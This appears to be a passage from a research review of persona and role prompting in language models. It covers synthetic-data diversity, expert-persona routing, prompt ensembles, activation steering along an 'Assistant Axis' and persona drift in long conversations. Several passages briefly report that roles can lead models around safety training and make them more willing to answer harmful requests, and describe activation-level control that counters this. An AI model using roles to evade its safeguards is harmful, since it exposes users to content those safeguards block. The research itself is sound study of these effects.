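GPT-5.4's slogans had an average similarity of 0.926 under the neutral prompt, compared with 0.596 for people's slogans, so $\rho$ was $0.074/0.404 = 0.18$. A value of 1 would mean that the model's slogans were as varied as people's. The table shows $\rho$ with the neutral prompt and then with the mixture:

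| Model | Unusual uses | Slogans | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.93 | 0.37 → 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.96 | 0.49 → 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.93 | 0.45 → 0.72 |

The mixture made the texts more varied in eight of the nine cases, but every estimate stayed below 1. Some of these gains are very large for such simple personas, but they may not depend on personality, because the experiment compared 32 different prompts with one. Testing 32 prompts that differed only in a star sign or a house number, like the placebo profiles in the annotation study by Schäfer and colleagues, would show how much of the gain comes from variation in the prompts alone. Diversity was also higher at the highest temperature than at the lowest in all nine cases. Azad and Baten trained no classifiers, so their results don't show whether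 the extra variety is useful in training data.

Other ways of adding variety can work as well as personas. Kambhatla and colleagues found that detailed personas reduced the compression factor of Llama 3.3 70B's responses from 2.77 to 2.71, where lower means less repetitive. Limiting response length without a persona reduced it to 2.57. They also compared instructions that models had written in Persona Hub roles with instructions written by people. The two human-written sets had compression factors of 2.47 and 2.58, while the two persona-based sets had factors of 2.84 and 3.20, so the personas had not made up for the repetitiveness of model-written text.

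Asking for several texts at once can also make synthetic data more varied. In *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), requesting 20 samples per prompt instead of one made the text less repetitive and raised classifiers' F1 by 6 to 43.8 points. When the samples share a request, the model can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them. But Choi, Lee and Cho (2026), in *DALDALL*, found that writing all the variants of a legal search query in one request made them less varied than writing them separately.

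### Personas in other training sets

Choi and colleagues had a small OpenAI model rewrite 1,000 queries from each of two legal collections, five times each, in roles such as attorney, prosecutor and judge. The rewritten queries shared fewer phrases with one another than queries from a plain prompt did, with overlap scores of 0.368 versus 0.435 in one collection and 0.318 versus 0.414 in the other. They were also 45% to 50% longer, which may account for some of the difference.

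Search models trained on the persona queries found relevant cases about as well as, or better than, models trained on the original or plainly rewritten queries. Each new query kept the original's list of matching cases, and the prompt specified the legal issue, test, precedents and statutes to preserve. A label kept this way is more likely to match the text than a topic taken from a reporter's job description.

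Personas seem to help less when a capable classifier already has real labelled examples. *Transition-Matrix Regularization for Next Dialogue Act Prediction in Counselling Conversations* (2026) describes a task in which a classifier predicts what kind of remark comes next, with very uneven classes. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to write extra examples of the rare kinds, then generated more from expert-designed client profiles. Synthetic text made up 81% of the final 8,487 examples.

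With the added data, two smaller classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT's family, improved slightly and two larger ones got worse. A simple recurrent network, an older kind of model that starts with no knowledge of language, improved from an F1 of 0.097 to 0.234. The experiment added both kinds of synthetic data together, so we can't tell what the personas contributed. The BERT models also had about 1,600 real examples to learn from, whereas DistilBERT in the persona-mixing experiment had only synthetic ones.

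The best pool of personas may also depend on whether the aim is to imitate a population or to train a classifier. Maximum likelihood gives most of the weight to common kinds of text, so the mixture produces few examples of rare ones. *Persona Generators* (2026) instead searches for personas that cover the full range of traits and opinions, including rare ones. Its personas matched the real distribution of human traits better than baselines designed to mirror human statistics, apparently because those baselines had collapsed into a few typical characters. For a news classifier, broader coverage could provide more of the borderline stories that are hardest to classify, but a persona's single topic label is also most likely to be wrong for those stories.

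## Can a system choose roles, or combine answers given under different prompts, to do better?

Systems that choose when to use a role, or combine answers given under several prompts, often do better than a single fixed prompt, but the gains are usually small. Much of the improvement may come from extra attempts, a second check or labelled data rather than from the roles.

### Choosing an expert for each question

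A developer whose assistant gets questions about both chest pain and interest rates can't write one expert role that suits them all. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested ways to pick a role automatically. They wrote 38 expert roles in six fields and 1,140 open-ended questions to go with them. GPT-4o mini answered every question with no role, as a generic expert, in the role whose text was closest to the question by embedding, and in a role that Gemini Flash picked from a shortlist of the closest ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers on six five-point scales, without knowing which prompt had produced them:

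| Quality | No role | Generic expert | Closest role | Role picked by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.78 | 4.81 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.78 |
| Correctness on time-sensitive facts | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Overall | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.38 |

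Roles made the answers deeper but less clear, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score. The researchers wrote the 38 roles to encourage professional terminology, which probably caused some of the loss in clarity. The generic expert prompt reduced clarity only about half as much. Answers in the retrieved roles were also longer, and model judges tend to favour length, so the gain in depth may partly reflect that preference.

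The role Gemini picked had the best overall score in medicine (4.46, compared with 4.39 for no role) and psychology (4.45, compared with 4.39). In finance, law, science and technology, no role was best. The kind of question mattered too. Gemini's role raised the overall score from 4.376 to 4.403 when users wanted advice, but lowered it from 4.435 to 4.319 when they wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

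Based on these figures, a system that used Gemini's role for advice and no role for explanations would average roughly 4.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.39 for never using a role. Sorting the questions perfectly by type would therefore gain about 0.02 points.

The method in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) recommends personas that worked on similar earlier questions. The paper counts a success if any recommended persona answers the new question correctly, and compares this success rate with the accuracy of one fixed persona. This comparison has the same flaw as picking the best of 162 roles after seeing the answer key, because it takes the correct answer to know which recommended persona is right.

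### Where expert personas helped and hurt

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* proposes PRISM, a system that learns whether to use a persona's behaviour at all. Hu, Rostami and Thomason designed it after testing 12 personas on six open-weight models. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no expert persona to 68.0% with a minimal one, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens.

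Results were better on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that another model scores from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised scores for extracting information from a text (by 0.65 points), science and engineering (0.60) and reasoning (0.40), and also for writing and role-play. They lowered scores for coding (by 0.65 points), humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10).

On one benchmark of 79 harmful requests, a "safety monitor" persona raised the model's refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, a gain of 14 refusals. The persona's description included directions to look for harm and maintain firm boundaries, so it was more like an instruction than a claim to expertise. The safety tests didn't measure whether the model refused more harmless requests.

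Hu, Rostami and Thomason explain the pattern by when a model learns each skill. It acquires factual knowledge in pretraining, from raw text, and learns to follow formats, adopt a tone and refuse harmful requests later, in instruction tuning. On their account, a persona strengthens the later skills and interferes with the earlier ones. Their results for individual models allow a test of this. The table shows how the matching expert prompt changed each MT-Bench score:

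| Category | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Role-play | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 |
| Extraction | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
| Mathematics | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 |

The results for Qwen and Llama mostly fit the account, but Mistral got worse at everything, including the writing and role-play that a persona should have helped. The paper also sorts tasks loosely. It lists reasoning among the skills learned in pretraining, then attributes the gain in reasoning to better formatting. Science and humanities questions both draw on factual knowledge, yet one score rose and the other fell.

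The MMLU losses may not be losses of knowledge either. In the final results for Qwen2.5 7B, the science and humanities experts scored the same as no persona (68.3% and 63.6%). The whole loss came from social science and miscellaneous subjects, which had no expert and used a "helpful assistant" persona instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, that persona cut accuracy on social science from 77.3% to 21.8%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, so lost knowledge can't fully explain the drop.

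The scoring method is a more likely explanation. On MMLU, a program took the model's most probable letter from A to D as its answer, without having it write anything. A persona that made one letter more probable on every question would lower the score without affecting the model's knowledge. MT-Bench graded full written answers, so part of the difference between the two kinds of task may come from how the researchers scored them.

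### How PRISM learns when to use a persona

PRISM's training has five stages:

1. For each of the 12 personas, the model writes requests that should benefit from that persona.
2. It answers each request with the persona and without it.
3. It compares the two answers twice, with their order swapped. The persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
4. A small network, called the gate, learns to predict from the request alone whether the persona will win.
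5. An adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model, learns from the winning answers. Training pushes the model with the adapter, but without the persona text, towards the probabilities that the original model gave with the persona.

In its simplest form, the gate computes

$$R(x) = \sigma(W\,h(x)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that represents the request after the model's first layer, and $W$ is a set of learned weights. The function $\sigma$ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. If the total is 0.4, the gate gives 0.60 and switches the adapter on. If it is −0.4, the gate gives 0.40 and the original model answers alone. The adapter leaves the first layer unchanged, so the gate gets the same input either way.

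For each request, PRISM therefore chooses between the original model and a single adapter trained on the successes of all 12 personas, rather than picking one persona. This also avoids sending a long persona description with each request. Hu and colleagues describe the pipeline as needing no outside model, although Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the persona descriptions using the ExpertPrompting template.

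The weakest part is the model's judgement of its own answers. In an earlier version, the model scored each answer separately, and Mistral preferred the mathematician's answer in 68 of 100 cases, even though an outside judge found that this persona had lowered its mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. Mistral was apparently rewarding longer answers. Comparing the answers side by side may help, but swapping their order only removes a preference for whichever comes first, so a judge that favours long answers will still choose the longer one both times.

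For Qwen, the gate had only 600 training examples, and the persona had not won in 318 of them. The gate's final accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 53% for always predicting that the persona would not win.

### What the gate gained

The overall score below is an average of 15 results on a scale of 0 to 100: eight MT-Bench categories, four groups of MMLU subjects and refusal rates on three safety tests. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows a much simpler rule, which uses the expert prompt on the safety tests and no persona anywhere else:

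| Model | No persona | Expert prompt | PRISM | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 64.6 | 70.3 | 69.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.9 | 71.4 | 81.5 | 80.2 |

PRISM did best in all three models. Without the gate, an adapter that was always on scored only 70.0, 67.3 and 80.5. In Qwen, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of the safety requests, so MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7% while refusals rose. In two reasoning models, the gate sent over 97% of requests to the original model, and the overall score rose by only 0.9 and 0.1.

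The simple rule comes close to PRISM's gain in Qwen and achieves about two-thirds of it in Llama. The rule has an unfair advantage because it is given the test each request comes from, whereas PRISM has to infer it. But many developers already run a separate check for harmful requests and could attach a safety prompt to it. The expert prompt also led to more refusals than PRISM did. In Llama, it raised the average refusal rate from 52.9% to 62.0%, while PRISM left it unchanged.

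PRISM's remaining advantage comes from MT-Bench, which has only ten questions per category. Qwen's average rose by 0.20, while the paper's margins of error for single categories are often around 0.5 points. All five models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger models would gain as much.

### Answering with and without a role

A system can avoid predicting whether a role will help by trying the prompt with and without the role and comparing the results. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, show how much this could gain in principle. In one run on AQuA's 254 algebra problems, adding a role corrected 40 answers and spoiled 35, raising accuracy from 51.2% to 53.1%. A system that always picked the right answer when either prompt produced one would have scored 66.9%.

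Their system, Jekyll & Hyde, first has a model suggest a suitable job for each question. The model then answers twice, once as "You are a" plus the job and once without a role. Acting as judge, it solves the problem again and chooses between the two answers, seeing them in both orders. It repeats the comparison until the two verdicts agree, and gives up after five attempts. These are the average accuracies over 12 sets of reasoning problems:

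| Model | No role | Role | Jekyll & Hyde |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.2% | 84.7% | 86.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.6% | 73.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1% | 78.4% | 80.3% |

The published version reports a gain of 9.98 points for GPT-4, but the role alone accounts for 8.5 of them. One dataset, the puzzle about joining last letters, contributes 6.1. GPT-4's accuracy there rose from 19.8% to 93.0%, probably because the role led it to write out its steps, as Kong and colleagues had found with GPT-3.5. Comparing the two answers added only 1.5 to 1.9 points beyond the role alone.

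Jekyll & Hyde runs the model about four times per question, so Kim and colleagues also compared it with a majority vote over repeated answers, using a similar or larger number of runs. On AQuA with GPT-4, voting scored 70.9% without a role and 73.2% with one, while Jekyll & Hyde scored 76.9%. In the other three comparisons, it beat the better of the two voting methods by 1.5 to 8.2 points.

But voting has no judge, and this judge is told to solve the problem independently before it compares the answers. The gain could therefore come from the extra attempt and the checking. Giving the same judge two answers written without a role would show whether the role helps.

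Some of the differences are also no larger than the variation between runs. On coin-flip problems with GPT-3.5, Jekyll & Hyde scored 64.0%, higher than the 60.8% reported for a perfect judge. A perfect judge could not score lower if both chose from the same answers, so the answers must have come from different runs.

A later method switches between the two prompts within a single answer. In Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Persona Switch*, the model writes each step of its reasoning both with and without a role and keeps the step in which it was more confident. Confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, averaged over the step. If the model gives one token 0.80 and the next 0.10, the gap for that token is 0.70. The table shows average accuracy on five reasoning tasks:

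| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% |
| Role | 35.9% | 57.6% | 67.6% |
| Random choice at each step | 40.6% | 61.5% | 71.5% |
| More confident step | 44.1% | 65.6% | 74.5% |

With both Llama models, choosing at random beat using either prompt throughout, so some of the benefit comes from alternating between prompts. Choosing the more confident step added another 3.1 to 4.1 points. The experiment didn't include alternating between two neutral wordings, which might work as well as alternating between a role and no role.

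### How to weight a vote

With more than two prompts, a system can let each one vote on a label. Prompts differ in accuracy, so it makes sense to give the better ones more weight. If a prompt is correct with probability $a$, and the prompts make their mistakes independently, the best weight is the log-odds

$$w = \ln \frac{a}{1 - a}.$$

Suppose three prompts judge whether a post is offensive, with accuracies of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60. Their weights are 1.10, 0.62 and 0.41. The two smaller weights add up to less than 1.10, so the best prompt wins even when both of the others disagree with it. The weighted vote therefore always gives the same label as the best prompt, and paying to run the other two gains nothing. A plain majority vote would be slightly worse, with an accuracy of 0.7425.

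If each prompt's weight were instead equal to its accuracy, the two weaker prompts would have a combined weight of 1.25, against 0.75 for the strongest, and would determine the answer whenever they agreed.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes mistakes under different prompts are independent. A model given several prompts tends to mislabel the same posts under each, because it misreads the same slang or misses the same joke. If two prompts almost always produce the same label, the second adds little information, but the formula still gives its vote full weight.

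### Four prompts and sixteen patterns

*Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, by Atil and colleagues, tested several ways of combining votes. The aim was to predict whether annotators from a certain group would find a social media post offensive. The eight groups combined gender with race, such as Asian men or Black women, and eight Llama and Qwen models made the predictions. Each model judged every post under four prompts:

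- The default prompt gave a definition of offensiveness and no demographic persona, though it did call the model a helpful assistant and an expert in linguistic analysis.
- The persona prompt told the model to imagine being, for example, an Asian man.
- The value profile described the group's values, as inferred by Gemini 1.5 Pro from 14 labelled posts.
- The optimized prompt began as a persona prompt, which GPT-4o repeatedly criticized and rewrote, using 200 labelled posts for training and validation.

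Eight models and eight groups made 64 cases. The plain persona prompt was significantly better than the default in 34 of them and worse in 7. The value profile was better in 42 and worse in 8, and the optimized prompt was better in 43 and worse in 5. None of the four prompts was best in every case. Votes weighted by accuracy beat the default in 50 cases and never did significantly worse.

Log-odds weights did almost exactly as well as weights based directly on accuracy, as we would expect from four prompts of similar accuracy. Three votes nearly always outweigh one under either formula, so the weights only matter when the vote splits two to two.

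Atil and colleagues got the best results from a support vector machine (SVM), a standard program that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between two classes. Its only input was the four votes. It beat the default prompt in 58 cases and the accuracy-weighted vote in 40, and lost to that vote in 3. The table shows F1 averaged over the eight groups, for five of the eight models. The distilled version of Llama had extra training on another model's reasoning:

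| Model | Default | Persona | Value profile | Optimized | Weighted vote | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

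The SVM helped the distilled Llama and Qwen2.5 14B most. For Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest of these models, it was almost no better than the plain persona prompt, which needs one request per post instead of four. Many differences are statistically significant mainly because the test sets are large, such as the set for white women, which has about 22,000 posts.

This SVM can do no more than a lookup table with 16 rows, because four yes-or-no votes can form only $2^4 = 16$ patterns and the SVM has to give every post with the same pattern the same label. A developer could also build such a table by finding the most common human label for each pattern in the training data.

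Such a table can still overrule the majority of the prompts, which a vote can't. Suppose that only the default prompt calls a post offensive, and that Hispanic women rated 58% (an invented figure) of the training posts with this pattern of answers as offensive. The table should then say "offensive", against three of the four votes. This correction is useful because models called fewer posts offensive under persona prompts, while Hispanic women had rated 65% of their posts offensive, the highest share of any group. For them, the value profile was significantly worse than the default in six of the eight models, and the SVM was better than the value profile in all eight.

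The SVM learns this correction from people's labels, so part of its advantage may have little to do with combining perspectives. A useful comparison would be to take the model's probability of "offensive" under one prompt and learn the best cut-off from the same labelled posts, but the paper doesn't include it. However, an SVM with all four votes did better than one with the best two or three, which suggests that each prompt added some information.

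The need for labels also limits where the method can be used. Training the combiner took a fifth of each group's data. For Native men, the smallest group, that was about 94 posts, or six per pattern on average. A developer with no ratings from a group can't build the table, though that is when a demographic persona would be most useful.

With more voters, a combiner can also fit chance patterns in the data. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) had 31 personas vote on which stories were most alike. A plain majority vote scored 70.25% on the test set. The researchers then tried all 7.9 million possible groups of eight personas on 200 examples. The best group scored 82.0% on those examples but only 70.5% on the test set.

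### Mixing personas during training

All these methods except PRISM require extra requests or longer prompts every time the system is used. *PerMix-RLVR* instead tries to make the model less sensitive to roles. It builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes correct solutions more likely. *PerMix-RLVR* adds a randomly drawn persona to the system prompt for each problem. The reward depends only on the answer, so the model learns to solve problems in any role.

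The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect this to work. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in every role. If $\mu$ is the original chance of success in a role, the new chance is

$$\alpha = \frac{c\,\mu}{c\,\mu + 1 - \mu},$$

where the factor $c$ is larger when training lets the model move further from its original behaviour. Suppose the model solves a problem 50% of the time as a mathematician and 30% of the time as a carpenter. If $c$ is 4, these rise to 80% and 63%. The carpenter's success rate was 60% of the mathematician's and is now 79% of it.

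To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school arithmetic and tested it on harder mathematics, in 16 roles that it had not met in training. The last column shows how consistently it stayed in character on a separate role-playing test, as scored by other models:

| Training | Worst role | Average | Best role | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 42.5% | 46.0% | 3.19 |
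| Verifiable rewards, no personas | 34.0% | 46.8% | 49.6% | 3.06 |
| Verifiable rewards, mixed personas | 41.0% | 47.1% | 48.6% | 3.41 |

Compared with ordinary training, mixing in personas raised the worst role's result by 7 points, hardly changed the average and slightly lowered the best result. This suits a company that lets customers write their own personas, because a poor choice does less damage. A developer who has already tested a role and found that it works would gain very little.

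A model that solves problems equally well in every role might be ignoring the roles. Ordinary training slightly lowered Llama's score for staying in character. Mixed training raised that score, but the average over all five parts of the role-playing test rose only from 2.79 to 2.87. The 16 roles included a "dumb" character and a kindergartener. For those two, high accuracy in mathematics is a sign that the model is playing the role poorly.

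## How well can the effect of a role be predicted and controlled?

Researchers can trace a role's effect through a model and measure how far the role moves the model from its default character. They can't yet use these measurements to predict which labels will change, so developers still have to test each role on the task.

### Tracing a role through a model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer in turn adds an update to the list. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying activations, describes two kinds of update. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks transform each token separately. A role can therefore influence a label only if attention carries information from the role's words to the position where the model produces its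 answer.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, looked for this route in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model MMLU questions in 16 student roles, such as "good student" and "Asian student", whose prompts differed by a single token. Activation patching then works as follows:

1. Run a question with a role that leads to the right answer, and store the activations.
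2. Run the same question with a role that leads to a wrong answer.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the output of one component with its stored output from the first.
4. Check whether the correct answer has gained on the others.

Suppose the correct answer is A, and in the second run the four options have raw scores of 2.0, 2.4, 1.0 and 0.6, so the model picks B. (The scores are invented.) After patching, they are 2.9, 2.3, 1.2 and 0.8. The score for A rose by 0.9, but the average also rose, from 1.5 to 1.8, so the gain that counts is

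$$\Delta_r = (2.9 - 2.0) - (1.8 - 1.5) = 0.6.$$

Feed-forward layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had consistently large effects. In the first feed-forward layer, patching only the position of the role word worked almost as well as patching every position. The early layers apparently turn a word like "Asian" into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then use to shape the answer.

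The roles themselves had small effects. The probability of the correct answer was on average 0.27 percentage points lower for student roles with negative descriptions than for those with positive ones, and roles based on race or colour followed no clear pattern. Patching also requires knowing both answers in advance, so it can be used to explain a changed answer but not to predict one. Poonia and Jain leave it to future work to explain why a given role gets some questions right and others wrong.

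### Distance from the default assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured whole characters instead of single words. They put 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, to three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each role had five system prompts and answered 240 questions. The researchers discarded responses in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and averaged the activations of the rest. They did the same for the model with no role or a neutral one. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

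$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}.$$

A response's position on this axis shows how close the model is to its default character. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are near the assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and hermits are near the opposite end. The main dimension along which roles differed was close to this axis in all three models and ordered the roles in nearly the same way.

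Professional roles of the kind developers use for labelling tend to produce activations close to the assistant's. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant's, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found similar continuity in Gemma 3 4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, many with a recognizable meaning. They compared the default assistant with four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote.

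In the middle of the three layers studied, the assistant shared 44 of the selected features with the roles but only 7 with the stories. One of the shared features, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of responses from the assistant and from every role, including the dog. Features for particular subjects, such as teaching or machinery, mostly appeared in later layers. A role therefore seems to add to the assistant more than replace it.

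Another feature, which makes the model write as an immersed character, was active in 4.3% of the assistant's responses, 45% of the teacher's and at least 97.5% of those from the other three roles. If a sports reporter role activates this feature about as often as the teacher role does, it would label most headlines much as the default assistant does, which would fit the small effects of expert roles on exams. But Danilov and colleagues studied short replies to emotional messages, not classification tasks, and four roles are too few to establish a rule about professions.

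Position on the Assistant Axis predicts some behaviour. Lu and colleagues assigned a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. Position in the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variance. Much of the remaining variance depends on the particular role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. For a classifier, distance might similarly help identify roles that are likely to change many labels, but not which labels they would change.

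The axis can also be used for control. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position $\tau$ and corrected any activation $h$ that fell below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the position on the axis. If the minimum is 5, a response at 3 moves up to 5 and a response at 7 stays at 7. On prompts that used a role to get around safety training, this method cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability tests. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best of several settings, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. The method requires access to the model's activations and would weaken a theatrical role even when a developer wanted one.

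### A large change in scores, a small change in direction

An internal measurement can miss most of a role's effect. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, studied replies to people seeking emotional support. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three aspects of empathy: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation and asking about it. For each aspect, they subtracted the average activations of 100 low-scoring replies from those of 100 high-scoring ones. Adding the resulting direction to a model's activations raised the score for that aspect in all three models tested.

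Roles changed the scores too, but barely moved the models along these directions. Telling a model that it was a "cynical person" lowered its score for acknowledging feelings by up to 0.74 points, compared with the role of "person". Yet no role changed the alignment with the matching direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, by more than 0.055. Ha and colleagues also calculated how much of each role's effect on the activations the three directions could account for. If $\Delta$ is the average change and $P\Delta$ is the part of it that lies along some combination of the three directions, that share is

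$$\frac{\lVert P\Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}.$$

It averaged only 2.6% to 3.1%, depending on the model.

This figure is low, but well above chance. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models, have 4,096 numbers, so three random directions would capture about 0.07% of a random change. The empathy directions captured around 40 times as much. A role also changes vocabulary, style and subject matter, and there is no reason to expect those changes to lie along an empathy direction.

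The mismatch between the scores and the alignment is stronger evidence. In Llama and Mistral, adding the direction itself changed the scores and the alignment together, while roles could change the scores with much less change in alignment. In Qwen, even adding the direction hardly changed the alignment, so the comparison is less informative. The researchers also built the directions from the last token of each reply but measured roles by averaging over all the tokens, which may have weakened the match. Monitoring only these directions would still have missed most of the cynical role's effect.

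One response is to look for several directions per role. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) trains a simple classifier to tell activations with a persona from activations without it. The researchers then remove the direction the classifier relied on, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than guessing. They can then strengthen or weaken all the directions they removed.

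On mathematics problems, this reduced the emoji use of Llama 3 8B by 54% or raised it by 71% when the prompt told it to use emoji. A single averaged direction reduced it by 17% or raised it by 30%. For a persona that refuses requests, though, the new method had no clear effect when used to reduce or increase refusals, while the single direction reduced them by 22%. Control seems easiest for surface style, and it is untested whether a developer could use it to correct a role's effect on labels.

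### Does a role last?

A model given a role may behave differently in a long conversation than in single-question tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different system prompts, for example one to reply in French and the other to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a program to check whether the reply still followed the model's instruction. Compliance fell noticeably within eight rounds, and the models began to follow each other's instructions.

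In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt fell from turn to turn. Li and colleagues suggest that this decay causes the drift, but their measurements show only that the two happen together.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, extended the test to more than 100 rounds, with seven newer models and eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. Each conversation was either an interview with the character or a series of ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and continued it with standard test questions, so they could compare early and late answers to the same question.

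The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and their in-character dialogue faded faster when users asked for ordinary tasks. The models' answers grew more like those they gave with no role, rather than becoming erratic, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%. This drift had some benefits, because the roles had initially made the models worse at following instructions and more willing to answer harmful requests. Every model drifted, though larger ones drifted less.

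Newer models still drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four model judges rated the student's symptoms every four turns. The researchers compared several remedies with doing nothing:

| Remedy | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| Brief reminder to follow the persona | 22–27% |
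| Repeating the whole persona | 35–38% |
| New instruction about the behaviours that had drifted | 87% |

Waiting until the judges detected drift worked no better than repeating the text on a fixed schedule. The 87% probably overstates the advantage of the new instructions, because the model that wrote them could see the judges' ratings on the same questionnaire the researchers used to measure drift.

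The default assistant can drift as well. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models snapshots from different points in a real coding session with 1,242 user turns, then asked questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" A model that would normally deny having preferences might then choose Python. For comparison, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and structure. In 17 of the 23 models, the real session lowered the score for sounding like an assistant by at least 0.30 points more than the filler did, on a scale from 0 to 3.

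Length alone therefore doesn't explain the change. The change was often present at the first measurement, and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues had found that coding conversations kept models close to the default assistant, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away. But their conversations had at most 15 turns, and the study measured activations instead of asking the models about their preferences.

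In classification, a developer can avoid most of this drift by sending each item in a new request. Labelling thousands of items in one conversation would be riskier, since it resembles the task-based dialogues in which roles faded fastest. Even in a new request, the item itself can still influence the model. Lu and colleagues could predict much of a response's position on the Assistant Axis from the latest user message alone ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77). A distressed post might therefore move a moderation model away from its default character while the model is labelling it.

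### Roles with unusual combinations of traits

Some roles are hard to establish. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, built personas by pairing a demographic label with an opinion that survey data showed to be common or uncommon in that group. One uncommon pairing is a political liberal who supports higher military spending. But 44.5% of the Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

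Seven models, all now outdated, wrote statements that each persona would agree with. GPT-4 then judged which side of the issue each statement supported. The table shows the average percentage that supported the opinion in the prompt:

| Topic | Opinion only | Usual combination | Unusual combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
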